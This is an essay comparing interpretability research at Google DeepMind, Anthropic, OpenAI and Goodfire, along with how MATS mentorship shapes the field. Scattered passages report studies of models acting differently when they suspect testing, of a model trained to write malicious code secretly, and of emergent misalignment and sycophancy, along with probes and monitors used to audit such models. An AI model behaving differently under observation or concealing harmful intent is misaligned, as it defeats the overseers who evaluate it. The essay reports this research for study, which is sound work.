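| ASAT put more effort into Gemini's training by July 2026 | Predicts it | Doesn't explain it | Corporate pressure |

A critic of Google would probably mention the probes first, but they are very weak evidence of a commercial motive, because a profit-minded manager and a disappointed scientist would both have chosen them.

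Neither explanation easily accounts for Gemma Scope 2. Google may have had a business reason to support it, because free tools make Gemma more attractive to researchers, who then find problems in the model and train students to use it. Or the team may have thought that other people would get more from autoencoders than it had.

The theoretical research that survives at Google DeepMind deserves less weight than it seems to. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind* lists a causal incentives group and an amplified oversight group among the company's safety teams, but a group can keep its name even if it loses half its members.

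Changes in Google's competitive position also help to separate the explanations. In late 2025 Gemini 3 outperformed its rivals and OpenAI declared a "code red" of its own. The interpretability team announced its turn on 1 December, around the time when Google was under the least competitive pressure. By summer 2026 Gemini 3.5 Pro had repeatedly missed its release dates, and some DeepMind engineers were complaining of burnout. That July, Shah and Farquhar wrote that ASAT was putting more weight on getting its work into Google's products. ASAT's move therefore follows Google's troubles much more closely than the interpretability team's turn does. But Shah and Farquhar gave safety reasons for the move, and the timing doesn't rule those out.

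### Who chose the test

The table leaves out the possibility that working at a product company made it seem natural for the interpretability team to judge autoencoders by a practical task. The team chose that standard before it knew the results. If Google's influence led to that choice, the disappointing results followed from it, and much of the corporate explanation would still hold. A team that cared only about describing a network accurately might have seen the same autoencoders as steady progress.

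The best evidence against a commercial explanation is that researchers elsewhere chose the same kind of standard. Wu and colleagues, a mostly Stanford group, had no chatbot to sell, and they published *AxBench* before the Google DeepMind team announced its decision. Commercial pressure may have made the team adopt a practical test sooner, but researchers could think of one without it.

It is harder to rule out that Google's corporate situation influenced how strongly the team reacted. Poor results on probing and steering would justify less work on autoencoders almost anywhere, but they don't by themselves require a team to give up complete reverse-engineering as a goal. A university group with ten years of funding might have looked for a better method of decomposing activations instead. The Google DeepMind team had Gemini, colleagues who wanted monitors, and new behaviour that few outsiders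 could study as closely. The team openly says this access affects which projects it chooses. Such access isn't pressure, but it makes the old programme easier to leave because the team has other worthwhile work to do.

That access existed in 2024 as well, when the team mostly studied Gemma, so it can't explain the timing of the change without another factor, such as the failed experiments or the models' new behaviour. The evidence for direct interference is weaker still. The engineers who spoke to Nolan described strain across the whole company, and her article doesn't mention interpretability. No public document shows an instruction to abandon reverse-engineering, or how much computing power the team asked for and got in 2025.

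## Interpretability research at other AI companies

It is hard to separate what Google wanted from what its researchers thought best using evidence from Google alone. Other companies offer a rough comparison because they earn their money differently. Google earns most of its money from advertising and can support slow research for years. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on selling access to their models and on investors' money, while Goodfire sells interpretability itself. If commercial pressure drives researchers away from ambitious work, Anthropic and OpenAI should have given it up before Google did.

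Anthropic and OpenAI moved in the opposite direction from Google DeepMind. In April 2025, a month after Google DeepMind's team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, Anthropic announced that it was putting more effort into interpretability. In November 2025, OpenAI presented a new attempt at the complete reverse-engineering of neural networks, less than three weeks before the Google DeepMind team gave up on that goal.

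### Anthropic's goal for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the tool he wanted to an MRI scanner. A scan would be very likely to find a wide range of problems in a model, such as a tendency to deceive or seek power. Developers would scan the model, correct it through training and scan it again. He would bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, but he thought extremely powerful AI might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic therefore aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

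Google DeepMind's team also took short timelines seriously, but used them to argue for research that would be useful sooner, while Amodei used them to argue for speeding up research that was still far from its goal. Expecting AGI soon therefore doesn't by itself imply that a company should choose less ambitious research.

Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, 30 million is at most 3% of the total. Anthropic had also begun to trace how features combine into circuits, using diagrams called attribution graphs. When someone asks Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" activates "Austin". Researchers had found only a small number of circuits, largely by hand,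 and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

Amodei also gave a commercial reason for the work. Lenders, for example, must by law be able to explain their mortgage decisions, so they can't use models that nobody can explain. He hoped interpretability would give Anthropic an advantage in such industries, and told competitors to invest more in it if they didn't want this to happen. A company's business interests can therefore favour deeper explanations as well as cheap monitors.

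### Audits before release

Anthropic has used interpretability to examine new models before releasing them. The best-known case is its steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Google DeepMind adopted as its main example of pragmatic research. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a more elaborate tool, which Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.6.

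One copy of the model receives an activation and writes a description of it. A second, shortened copy receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards a description if the rebuilt activation is close to the original. This reward doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the researchers start by training both copies on summaries of ordinary text, then penalise the first copy if its descriptions drift too far from readable language. After training, the rebuilt activations accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

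Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian, well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers were still in the original language.

The descriptions can also contain false details, such as a reference to a king who doesn't appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur over several neighbouring tokens and check them by other means. One of the most important uses of the descriptions is finding out whether a model privately suspects it is being tested, but the researchers can't directly check their accuracy here because nobody knows what the model really believes. They found that the descriptions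 mentioned testing more often for artificial scenarios than for real use, and less often after they made a scenario more realistic.

This is close to the work Google DeepMind recommends, because it starts with odd behaviour in a frontier model and ends with an explanation that researchers can check. The method is complicated, though, and its training minimises reconstruction error, the measure that misled the Google team in 2024. But Anthropic also tested the tool on a practical task, in which AI agents had to find out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. Agents with the descriptions did better than agents with the rival tools. So a team can meet Google DeepMind's standard for judging results without following its advice to start with the simplest method.

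### The Jacobian lens

According to Google DeepMind, Jack Lindsey's curiosity-led project at Anthropic on the AI assistant's persona also eventually produced a practical test of whether strengthening the "assistant" direction would make a model harder to trick.

A larger project from Anthropic began with global workspace theory, from neuroscience. According to the theory, the brain does most of its work in specialised processes that people aren't aware of, and makes a small amount of information available to all of them at once. People can report that information and reason with it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in Claude. They searched for representations the model could put into words, and found that it also used them for reasoning.

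Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in an activation would affect what the model says, now or later. For each layer $\ell$, they computed

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the activation in the last layer for the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how a tiny change in the first affects the second, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over token positions and 1,000 prompts. The model's own matrix $W_U$ converts its final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The product $W_U J_\ell$ therefore has one row per token. Each row is a direction in the activation space of layer $\ell$ and works much like a linear probe for that token, but needs no labeled examples.

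The averaging matters because a concept has different effects in different sentences. In a question about legs, a stronger "spider" representation makes the word "eight" more likely. Over a thousand unrelated prompts, these context-specific effects should mostly cancel out, while the tendency to say "spider" remains.

In one experiment, the researchers gave Claude the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens showed it in the middle layers. To find out whether the model was using this representation, they wrote the activation as

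$$h = c_1 v_{\text{spider}} + c_2 v_{\text{ant}} + r$$

where $v_{\text{spider}}$ and $v_{\text{ant}}$ are the lens directions for the two words and $r$ is everything else. They then exchanged the two amounts:

$$h' = c_2 v_{\text{spider}} + c_1 v_{\text{ant}} + r$$

If the activation contained 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", it now contains 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". The rest of the activation and the prompt stay the same. Claude's answer changed to 6, the number of legs on an ant.

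Across 50 questions that needed a similar hidden step, the exchange produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Exchanging "spider" for "ant" started to work about 17% earlier in the network than exchanging "8" for "6" directly, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then looks up how many legs it has. If the "ant" direction worked only because it contained a little of the answer "6", both exchanges should have started to work at the same depth.

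Another experiment tested how much of a concept's representation matters for this reasoning. The researchers found a direction for each hidden concept without using the lens, then split it into a part that a few lens directions could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for about 10% to 15% of the variation. Swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When the researchers also prevented the remainder from affecting the lens directions in later layers, the remainder's figure fell to 6%.

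This is encouraging for anyone who hopes partial understanding will be enough, because much of the deliberate reasoning seems to happen in a small, readable part of the activations. But some behaviour doesn't depend on that part. When the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in these activations, it said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. Yet when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The lens might also miss harmful behaviour that a model had learned so well that it became automatic.

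The lens found warning signs in models that researchers had trained to misbehave. In one trained to write malicious code, the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick". According to ZURB's *You can see inside the model now you still can't trust it*, Tom McGrath of Goodfire warned that the lens may not show everything present in a model, and that an audit needs more of a guarantee.

### A review from Google DeepMind

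Anthropic asked outside experts to comment on the paper and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One of the experts, Neel Nanda, found the evidence for a kind of working memory inside models overwhelming but doubted some of the more specific claims about it.

Nanda and two researchers he was mentoring repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Several experiments worked, including those on translation, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because Qwen is a weaker model or because the team had made mistakes. On questions with a hidden step, exchanging the answers directly always worked better than exchanging the hidden concepts, so the objection about smuggled answers still stands for Qwen. Nanda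 suspected that his questions had been too easy.

He also questioned an experiment in which Claude misbehaved more in tests after Gurnee and colleagues removed its representations of concepts such as "fake" and "fictional". Removing them may stop the model from writing those words in its reasoning. The change in behaviour could then come from the missing words rather than from a change in the model's unstated beliefs.

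In his commentary, Nanda expects sparse autoencoders to produce more noise than the lens but also to capture more of the important concepts, because the lens is limited to concepts that a single token can express. The lens is much easier to make. His team used 25 prompts instead of 1,000, and a rough version for a model with 397 billion parameters took about an hour on eight graphics processors. He thought the lens was worth trying on Gemini, mainly to suggest explanations for suspicious behaviour that researchers would then test in other ways.

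Nanda points out that the lens reveals which concepts a model is using but little about how the model computes them, so even this success falls well short of reverse-engineering. Still, it is some evidence in favour of choosing research out of curiosity, since the researchers began with a question about the brain and ended with a tool that Google DeepMind wanted to use. One success can't show how often such projects fail, and the Google team's own examples have the same problem.

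### OpenAI's ambitious bet

In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which it had formed a year earlier to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just left, and Leike soon joined Anthropic. OpenAI continued to do interpretability research. In June it published a study in which Leo Gao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens, according to DeepScience's *Mechanistic interpretability 2026*.

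OpenAI later used autoencoders to investigate emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. In 2025, Wang and colleagues compared a model before and after such training. They picked out the latents whose activity had changed most, then strengthened or weakened each one to see whether the misbehaviour changed.

A latent's activity can change a great deal without affecting the model's answer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore ranked latents by a rough estimate of their effect. They multiplied how far a latent's activity was from its usual level by how much each extra unit would favour the bad answer. For example, a latent 10 units above its usual level with an effect of 0.01 per unit scores 0.1. A latent only 2 units above its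 usual level, but with an effect of 0.3 per unit, scores 0.6 and ranks higher.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried this on a model trained to give false health information and on another that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. The same latent ranked first in both cases. It was most active on angry political writing, and strengthening it produced the largest increases in both kinds of bad behaviour. A researcher studying false health advice would probably not have thought to build a probe for provocative rhetoric, so this is a good example of the kind of discovery for which the Google DeepMind team still recommends autoencoders. But Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared their latents only with other latents, so the result doesn't show that autoencoders work better than simpler methods here. Their post appeared on 1 December 2025, the day Google DeepMind announced its change of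 direction.

OpenAI's more ambitious project aims to avoid tangled networks altogether. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with nearly all their weights set to zero, so that each neuron has only a few dozen connections. In one task, a model completing Python code has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Two neurons detect whether there is a quotation mark and whether it is single or double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type. This circuit still did the task after the researchers deleted the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections.

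Such circuits are roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability, according to the paper as quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI experiment finds that sparse models could give AI builders the tools*. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) has since extended the idea from circuits for chosen behaviours to single weights.

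The main problem with weight-sparse transformers is their cost. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, one of the OpenAI researchers concedes that the models are extremely expensive to train and run, and that nobody is likely to train a frontier model this way. The researchers hope to extract sparse circuits from ordinary models or find cheaper ways to train interpretable ones.

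OpenAI called the project "a very ambitious bet" and largely shared the Google team's view of what was useful at the time. It described reading a model's chain of thought as immediately useful, and reverse-engineering as less so. But it also warned that chains of thought might stop being informative, and it wanted a fallback. Gao makes a related argument about methods that may break in defending full understanding. The two companies differed mainly over how much to invest in a long-term alternative.

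OpenAI's position in 2026 is less clear. It still emphasizes readable reasoning, and reportedly limited a new technique in GPT-6 Astra to protect it. OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* features a method for choosing data for safety tests and an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling for stronger safeguards, but a blog's front page is weak evidence of how a company spends its research budget. A change of staff may be better evidence. Dan Mossing led OpenAI's mechanistic interpretability team in November 2025, according to an *MIT Technology Review* article quoted by mishka_discord (2025). By May 2026 he was a co-author of Anthropic's paper on natural language autoencoders.

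### Goodfire

Goodfire, which has no chatbot of its own, sells tools, including a service called Ember, for understanding and steering other organisations' models. Longterm Wiki reports that the company raised $50 million in April 2025 and that investors valued it at $1.25 billion by February 2026. Anthropic invested in the 2025 round.

Goodfire has a reason to be practical because its customers mostly need tools that work. They can buy a detector for personal information without caring whether anyone understands the whole model. But Goodfire would lose much of its business if customers could get equally good results by prompting a model or training a plain linear probe themselves, so it has the strongest commercial reason of the four companies to believe that interpretability methods have advantages over simple ones. Its argument that published tests have underestimated autoencoders fits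 that interest.

### What the comparison can support

| Company | Main source of income | Major autoencoder work | What changed, and when | Recent work | Stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | Google's advertising and cloud services | Over 30 million latents in more than 400 dictionaries (2024), then the larger Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Cut back autoencoder research in March 2025 and announced in December that it had dropped full reverse-engineering | Probes, investigations of odd behaviour, open tools | Poor results on practical tasks, more interesting models, AGI possibly soon |
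| Anthropic | Access to Claude | About 34 million latents in one dictionary (2024) | Moved from listing features to tracing circuits by April 2025, then added new ways to read activations in 2026 | Audits, study of models' internal reasoning, some autoencoder research | Interpretability must mature before AI becomes too powerful |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT subscriptions and access to its models | 16 million latents in one dictionary (2024) | Announced weight-sparse models in November 2025 | Chain-of-thought monitoring, debugging with autoencoders, sparse models | Readable reasoning is useful now but may not last |
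| Goodfire | Interpretability tools and services | Autoencoders for other companies' open models | No announced change of direction | Detection and steering for customers | Published tests underestimate autoencoders |

The sizes in the table are only a rough guide to investment. Google's latents are spread over many layers of several models and probably overlap, while each of the other two figures is for a single location in one larger model. Still, all three developers invested heavily in the same method in 2024, so a lack of early commitment wasn't the reason Google DeepMind cut back its research.

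All three companies also ran into the limits of sparse autoencoders. Anthropic kept its ambitious goal and added other ways to read activations, though its *Circuits Updates* (2026) post for June still includes a new kind of sparse autoencoder. OpenAI began training networks that might be easier to understand. Google DeepMind's team gave up on complete reverse-engineering. The disappointing results help explain why each company looked for something new, but not why only Google DeepMind's team dropped that goal.

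Commercial pressure doesn't explain the difference either, at least not in the simple sense that poorer companies have to be more practical. One could argue that Anthropic's ambition also serves its business, since it sells itself as the company that takes safety seriously and hopes to sell explanations to banks. But if commercial incentives can explain both keeping the goal and dropping it, knowing how a company makes money doesn't help much in predicting what its researchers will do.

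There are also only three companies to compare. If Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had each tossed a coin to decide whether to keep the ambitious goal, one would have differed from the other two 75% of the time, because all three agree in only two of the eight equally likely outcomes. Google DeepMind's position as the odd one out therefore needs no special explanation.

The research leaders differ at least as much as the businesses do. Chris Olah made understanding whole networks a central goal at Anthropic from the start. Gao defends the pursuit of full understanding at OpenAI, while Nanda prefers short feedback loops. Each company has one influential person or group, so nobody can separate the company's influence on the research from the researchers' own preferences. If OpenAI keeps investing in sparse models after Mossing's move, its commitment probably goes beyond one leader's preferences.

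The companies are also connected through their researchers, so when two of them start doing similar work, one may have learned from the other. Olah worked on interpretability at Google and OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. McGrath worked on it at DeepMind before co-founding Goodfire, and he commented on a draft of Amodei's essay. Josh Engels and Subhash Kantamneni led the probing study together under Nanda. Engels then went to Google DeepMind, and Kantamneni went to Anthropic, where he helped lead the work on natural language autoencoders. Anthropic also gave Nanda an advance draft of the Jacobian lens paper so that he could try to replicate it.

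With that caution, the companies seem to be converging on audits. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have all used interpretability or related methods to explain particular cases of bad behaviour, and demand for such explanations is likely to grow. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that every frontier developer now has a team working out what its own AI is doing. It quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, who wrote that audits are "starting to get really hard" and will need new techniques, such as those from interpretability.

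The companies agree less about how to monitor models in everyday use. In January 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic both published systems that combine low-compute probes with slower classifiers, and *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) reviewed the two together because their designs were so similar. OpenAI has put more emphasis on reading the chain of thought.

The companies' long-term goals still differ, but less than the words "ambitious" and "pragmatic" suggest. Amodei's goal for 2027 is to detect most problems reliably, which might not require a complete account of the network. That is still far more than Google DeepMind's team expects from interpretability, because a scan that reliably finds most problems would also give some assurance when it finds none. Anthropic's published tools can't yet provide that assurance, and OpenAI's sparse circuits come from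 models much smaller than the ones it sells.

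## Mentorship and the direction of the field

Google DeepMind's interpretability team influences many researchers outside the team through its choice of problems, because its members supervise trainees, release tools, publish advice and hire people. If Google's business influenced the team's views, that influence could spread in the same ways to researchers who have never worked for the company.

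### The MATS programme

MATS, an independent charity, pairs people who want to do AI safety research with mentors from AI companies, nonprofits and government institutes. Fellows work full-time for about 12 weeks, usually in Berkeley or London, and over 80% of those who apply for a further 6 to 12 months are accepted. For the round starting in January 2027, MATS offers each fellow $6,400 a month plus housing, and up to $16,000 a month of computing power for technical work. A mentor at Google can therefore start a project with two extra researchers without hiring anyone.

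MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* reports that 631 researchers have taken part since late 2021 and have produced more than 220 papers. MATS put the number of researchers at 446 when it invited applications for summer 2026. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes that round as the largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. An admissions analysis by MATS (2026) reports about 2,200 applicants, so roughly one in 18 got a place.

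In August 2026 MATS reported that 75% of the alumni who finished before 2026 worked in AI safety or security. Such figures can depend heavily on who answers a survey. In 2024, 78% of the alumni who replied to MATS were doing alignment work, but only 72 people, or 46%, replied. The true share could have been anywhere from 36%, if none of the others worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. MATS warns that its 2025 survey also drew mostly engaged and successful alumni. In that survey, 32 people credited the programme with improving their skills and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor, so mentors can affect careers as well as projects.

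### Nanda's stream

MATS divides its fellows into streams, each with its own mentors and subject. Nanda's stream has a separate admissions process. According to MATS at the time, the winter 2023–24 process was a month-long remote course that ended in a research sprint.

The process has since become longer. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, Nanda asked applicants for the round that began in autumn 2025 to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice. About 32 joined a five-week online programme, with three weeks of part-time preparation and a two-week sprint in pairs. The eight or so with the best sprint projects went on to 12 weeks of research in Berkeley. Nanda meets each pair for an hour and a half a week while they write a paper. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) announced another round of the same size,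 with the research starting in June.

By mid-2025, Nanda had mentored 50 junior researchers and supervised more than 30 MATS papers. Seven of his former trainees were doing interpretability research at frontier AI companies, and two led research teams at the UK's AI Security Institute. By the summer 2026 round, he had mentored about 60 people, roughly a tenth of everyone who has been through MATS.

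Many more people take part in the online programme, and some find work with other mentors. After one round in 2025, five people who did not get a research place with Nanda joined other MATS streams, and he helped eight to ten people write papers based on their sprint projects. Arthur Conmy, a former trainee who now works for Nanda, has his own MATS stream and interviews sprint participants Nanda doesn't take.

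MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* gives some idea of how other mentors rate Nanda's trainees. In the summer 2026 admissions, at least one stream ranked 13 of 23 Nanda trainees (57%) as candidates it might accept, compared with 19% of all applicants who reached the final stage of the empirical track. Fourteen of the 23 had failed MATS's automated scoring, but eight of those were still ranked. The sample is small, and some of the rankings may have come from Nanda himself, in which case the figures would partly reflect his preference for people he had already chosen.

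### How a mentor influences a project

Mentors at MATS differ in how much they decide for fellows. In one cybersecurity stream, mentors set the direction and leave the tactics to the fellows. In a large shared stream, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects, and fellows have about a week to try some before stating their preferences.

Nanda lets applicants choose their own problem, but he gives them a long list of suggestions and tells them he will be more excited about work that matches his interests. He describes his main role as lending trainees his "research taste", which includes helping them choose problems, design experiments and recognise dead ends. In one 2025 round, five of his eight trainees had little previous experience in interpretability, so they had good reason to rely on his judgement. With about 32 people competing for eight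 places, applicants also have a reason to guess what he will like. But he says his ideal application teaches him something new, which gives them some reason to disagree with him.

Nanda's trainees heard about the pragmatic approach before the December announcement. In his 2025 call for applications, he said he was fairly pessimistic about complete reverse-engineering and now had a higher bar for basic science. He called sparse autoencoders useful but warned that it was easy to waste effort on them when a simpler method would do.

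Neel Nanda's MATS mentor profile dates his growing pessimism about ambitious interpretability to mid-2024. That is about when the team released Gemma Scope, and several months before the main tests of autoencoders on practical tasks. The poor results of early 2025 may have confirmed his doubts, but on this account they didn't start them. The profile is brief, was written later, when he already had about 50 alumni, and doesn't explain what changed his mind. It is still a reason to doubt that one failed experiment caused the whole turn.

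### The probing study as a mentorship project

The probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues was a trainee project that influenced the team supervising it. Engels, who worked on it with Kantamneni, had already written several interpretability papers that Nanda admired. The two posted early results, but after a few more months of work the results were substantially more negative. In March 2025 the study was among the team's reasons for cutting back autoencoder research.

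The project's attention probe also influenced the design of the probes for Gemini. Engels, by then a member of the team, co-wrote the December post that recommended practical tasks to the rest of the field.

This is a good example of mentorship correcting a mistake quickly. The trainees published a result that went against the method their mentor's team had spent a year on, and the team acted on it. But their mentor may already have had doubts about ambitious work, and he teaches trainees to compare methods with strong baselines. Former trainees' support for the pragmatic approach therefore shouldn't count as independent evidence for it.

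### Papers on models that reason

In a companion post to the December announcement, the team recommends research on models that reason at length and cites several papers it supervised as signs of progress.

One of them, "Thought anchors", treats each sentence of a chain of thought as a step that depends on the earlier ones. "Thought branches" fixes the beginning of a chain of thought and has the model write the rest many times, to estimate how likely each final answer is from that point. Google DeepMind explains that researchers can use this to measure how much a sentence matters. They resample the reasoning 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it, then compare how often the model reaches the right answer.

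Suppose the model is right in 40 of the runs that start before the sentence and 85 of those that start after it. The sentence has raised the chance of a right answer by about 45 percentage points. The standard error of this difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{100} + \frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{100}} \approx 0.06$$

or 6 points, so the effect is clearly real. A rise from 60 to 65 could easily be chance. For a chain of 100 sentences, researchers need about 10,000 continuations, because the end of one sentence is also the start of the next. A sentence may also appear unimportant because the model nearly always writes something equivalent when it tries again, even though the rest of the reasoning depends on it.

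A third paper, "Base models know how to reason; thinking models learn when", compares models before and after reasoning training. They differed mostly in a few habits, such as going back to correct a mistake. The base model could also do this if researchers made it write "wait", but it was bad at judging when to.

Researchers can do work like this on open models, without access to Gemini, so other groups can easily take it up or check it. It also shows how the team influences the field through supervision. The team decided in March 2025 to work on reasoning models, supervised papers on them, and then used those papers to persuade others that the subject was neglected and tractable.

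### Tools, advice and hiring

The team's results discouraged research on sparse autoencoders, although Gemma Scope made that research easier. Joseph Bloom, who trained under Nanda and is now head of model transparency at the AI Security Institute, wrote SAE Lens, an open software package for working with sparse autoencoders. MATS credits its fellows with helping to develop this area of research. So part of the network that helped make the method popular later produced evidence against it.

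Nanda also gives applicants about 600,000 tokens of software documentation, tutorials, important papers and his own blog posts to load into Gemini while they work. Applicants who do this get AI help based on material he chose. The collection is direct evidence of what newcomers are encouraged to read, but not of whether they agree with it.

The team's public statements reach people who never apply. Google DeepMind cut back only its basic research on sparse autoencoders, but in May 2025 Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote that it had deprioritised its work on mechanistic interpretability. A reader who knew only their version might have concluded that a leading team had given up on the field. The team can't fully control the effect of its advice, because other people can report a decision about one method as a judgment on the whole field.

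Hiring is the easiest channel to document. At least two of the December post's eight authors, Conmy and Engels, had trained under Nanda. Conmy now asks fellows in his stream to test interpretability methods on safety problems and compare them with baselines, so a second generation is learning a similar approach. Some of this is selection, since Nanda would naturally hire people whose work he already liked.

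### Field size and paper counts

Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents work on pragmatic interpretability. In July 2025 Nanda told Wiblin that mechanistic interpretability had grown to a couple of hundred people. These figures suggest pragmatic work makes up 15% to 30% of the field, but the categories are loose. The review lists the philosopher David Chalmers and Dario Amodei under pragmatic interpretability, though Amodei's hope for an MRI scanner for AI is much closer to the older ambition.

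Nanda's trainees could account for between 6% and 39% of that work, based on the review's estimate of its size and assuming all of them did pragmatic work. Two 12-week rounds a year with eight people each are equivalent to about four full-time researchers, or about 12 if everyone stayed for another six months.

There doesn't seem to be a published count of sparse autoencoder papers from before and after March 2025. A count would be useful, but a fall alone wouldn't prove that Google DeepMind caused it. Other researchers could read *AxBench* and reach the same conclusion independently. The arrival of reasoning models would also have drawn people away from autoencoders even if the team had said nothing. Some researchers may have moved to related methods, such as transcoders, that a search for "sparse autoencoder" could miss.

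A trainee project takes at least 12 weeks and often many months more, so a drop in April 2025 would be too early to be a response to the team's post. A drop in 2026 would fit better, but many other things had changed by then. To measure the team's influence, someone could check whether researchers who trained with Nanda or worked with his team stopped working on autoencoders sooner than similar researchers who did neither. Even if they did, people who already shared his doubts might have been more likely to apply to him.

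Autoencoder research also continued into 2026 at Anthropic and other groups. There would probably have been much less of it if the field simply followed Nanda's team.

### One mentor's judgement

A good mentor can save newcomers from spending months on a bad idea, but newcomers who rely on the same mentor are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose four pairs of trainees choose their projects independently, and each has a 60% chance of choosing a useful direction. On average, 2.4 of the projects will be useful, and the chance that all four are useless is $0.4^4$, or about 3%. If all four instead follow one mentor who is right 70% of the time, the average rises to 2.8, but the chance that all four are useless rises to 30%.

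These numbers are invented, and they exaggerate the danger because Nanda supports several kinds of project at once and trainees don't always take his advice. The trade might well be worthwhile for one round of trainees, but it is riskier for a field of a few hundred people, where a shared mistake can last for years. The team's 2024 work on autoencoders is an example of a shared mistake by an experienced group.

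Dan Hendrycks made a stronger version of this criticism when he complained about deference to Chris Olah and accused the AI safety community of a "genius worship culture". Many forum readers marked that they disagreed, which surprised him, though at least one thought the criticism was valid. Their votes don't settle whether people defer too much, since a community that did might be slow to notice it.

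Nanda seems to see deference as a problem too, since it is why he keeps his AGI forecasts private. But Leo Gao, David Bau and Yogesh all published objections to the pragmatic approach or defences of a different one, and Olah's colleagues at Anthropic kept their more ambitious goal. Gao and Bau, however, already had established careers and research groups. It is much harder for a trainee to reject advice from a mentor who decides who gets a research place and may later write the trainee's reference.
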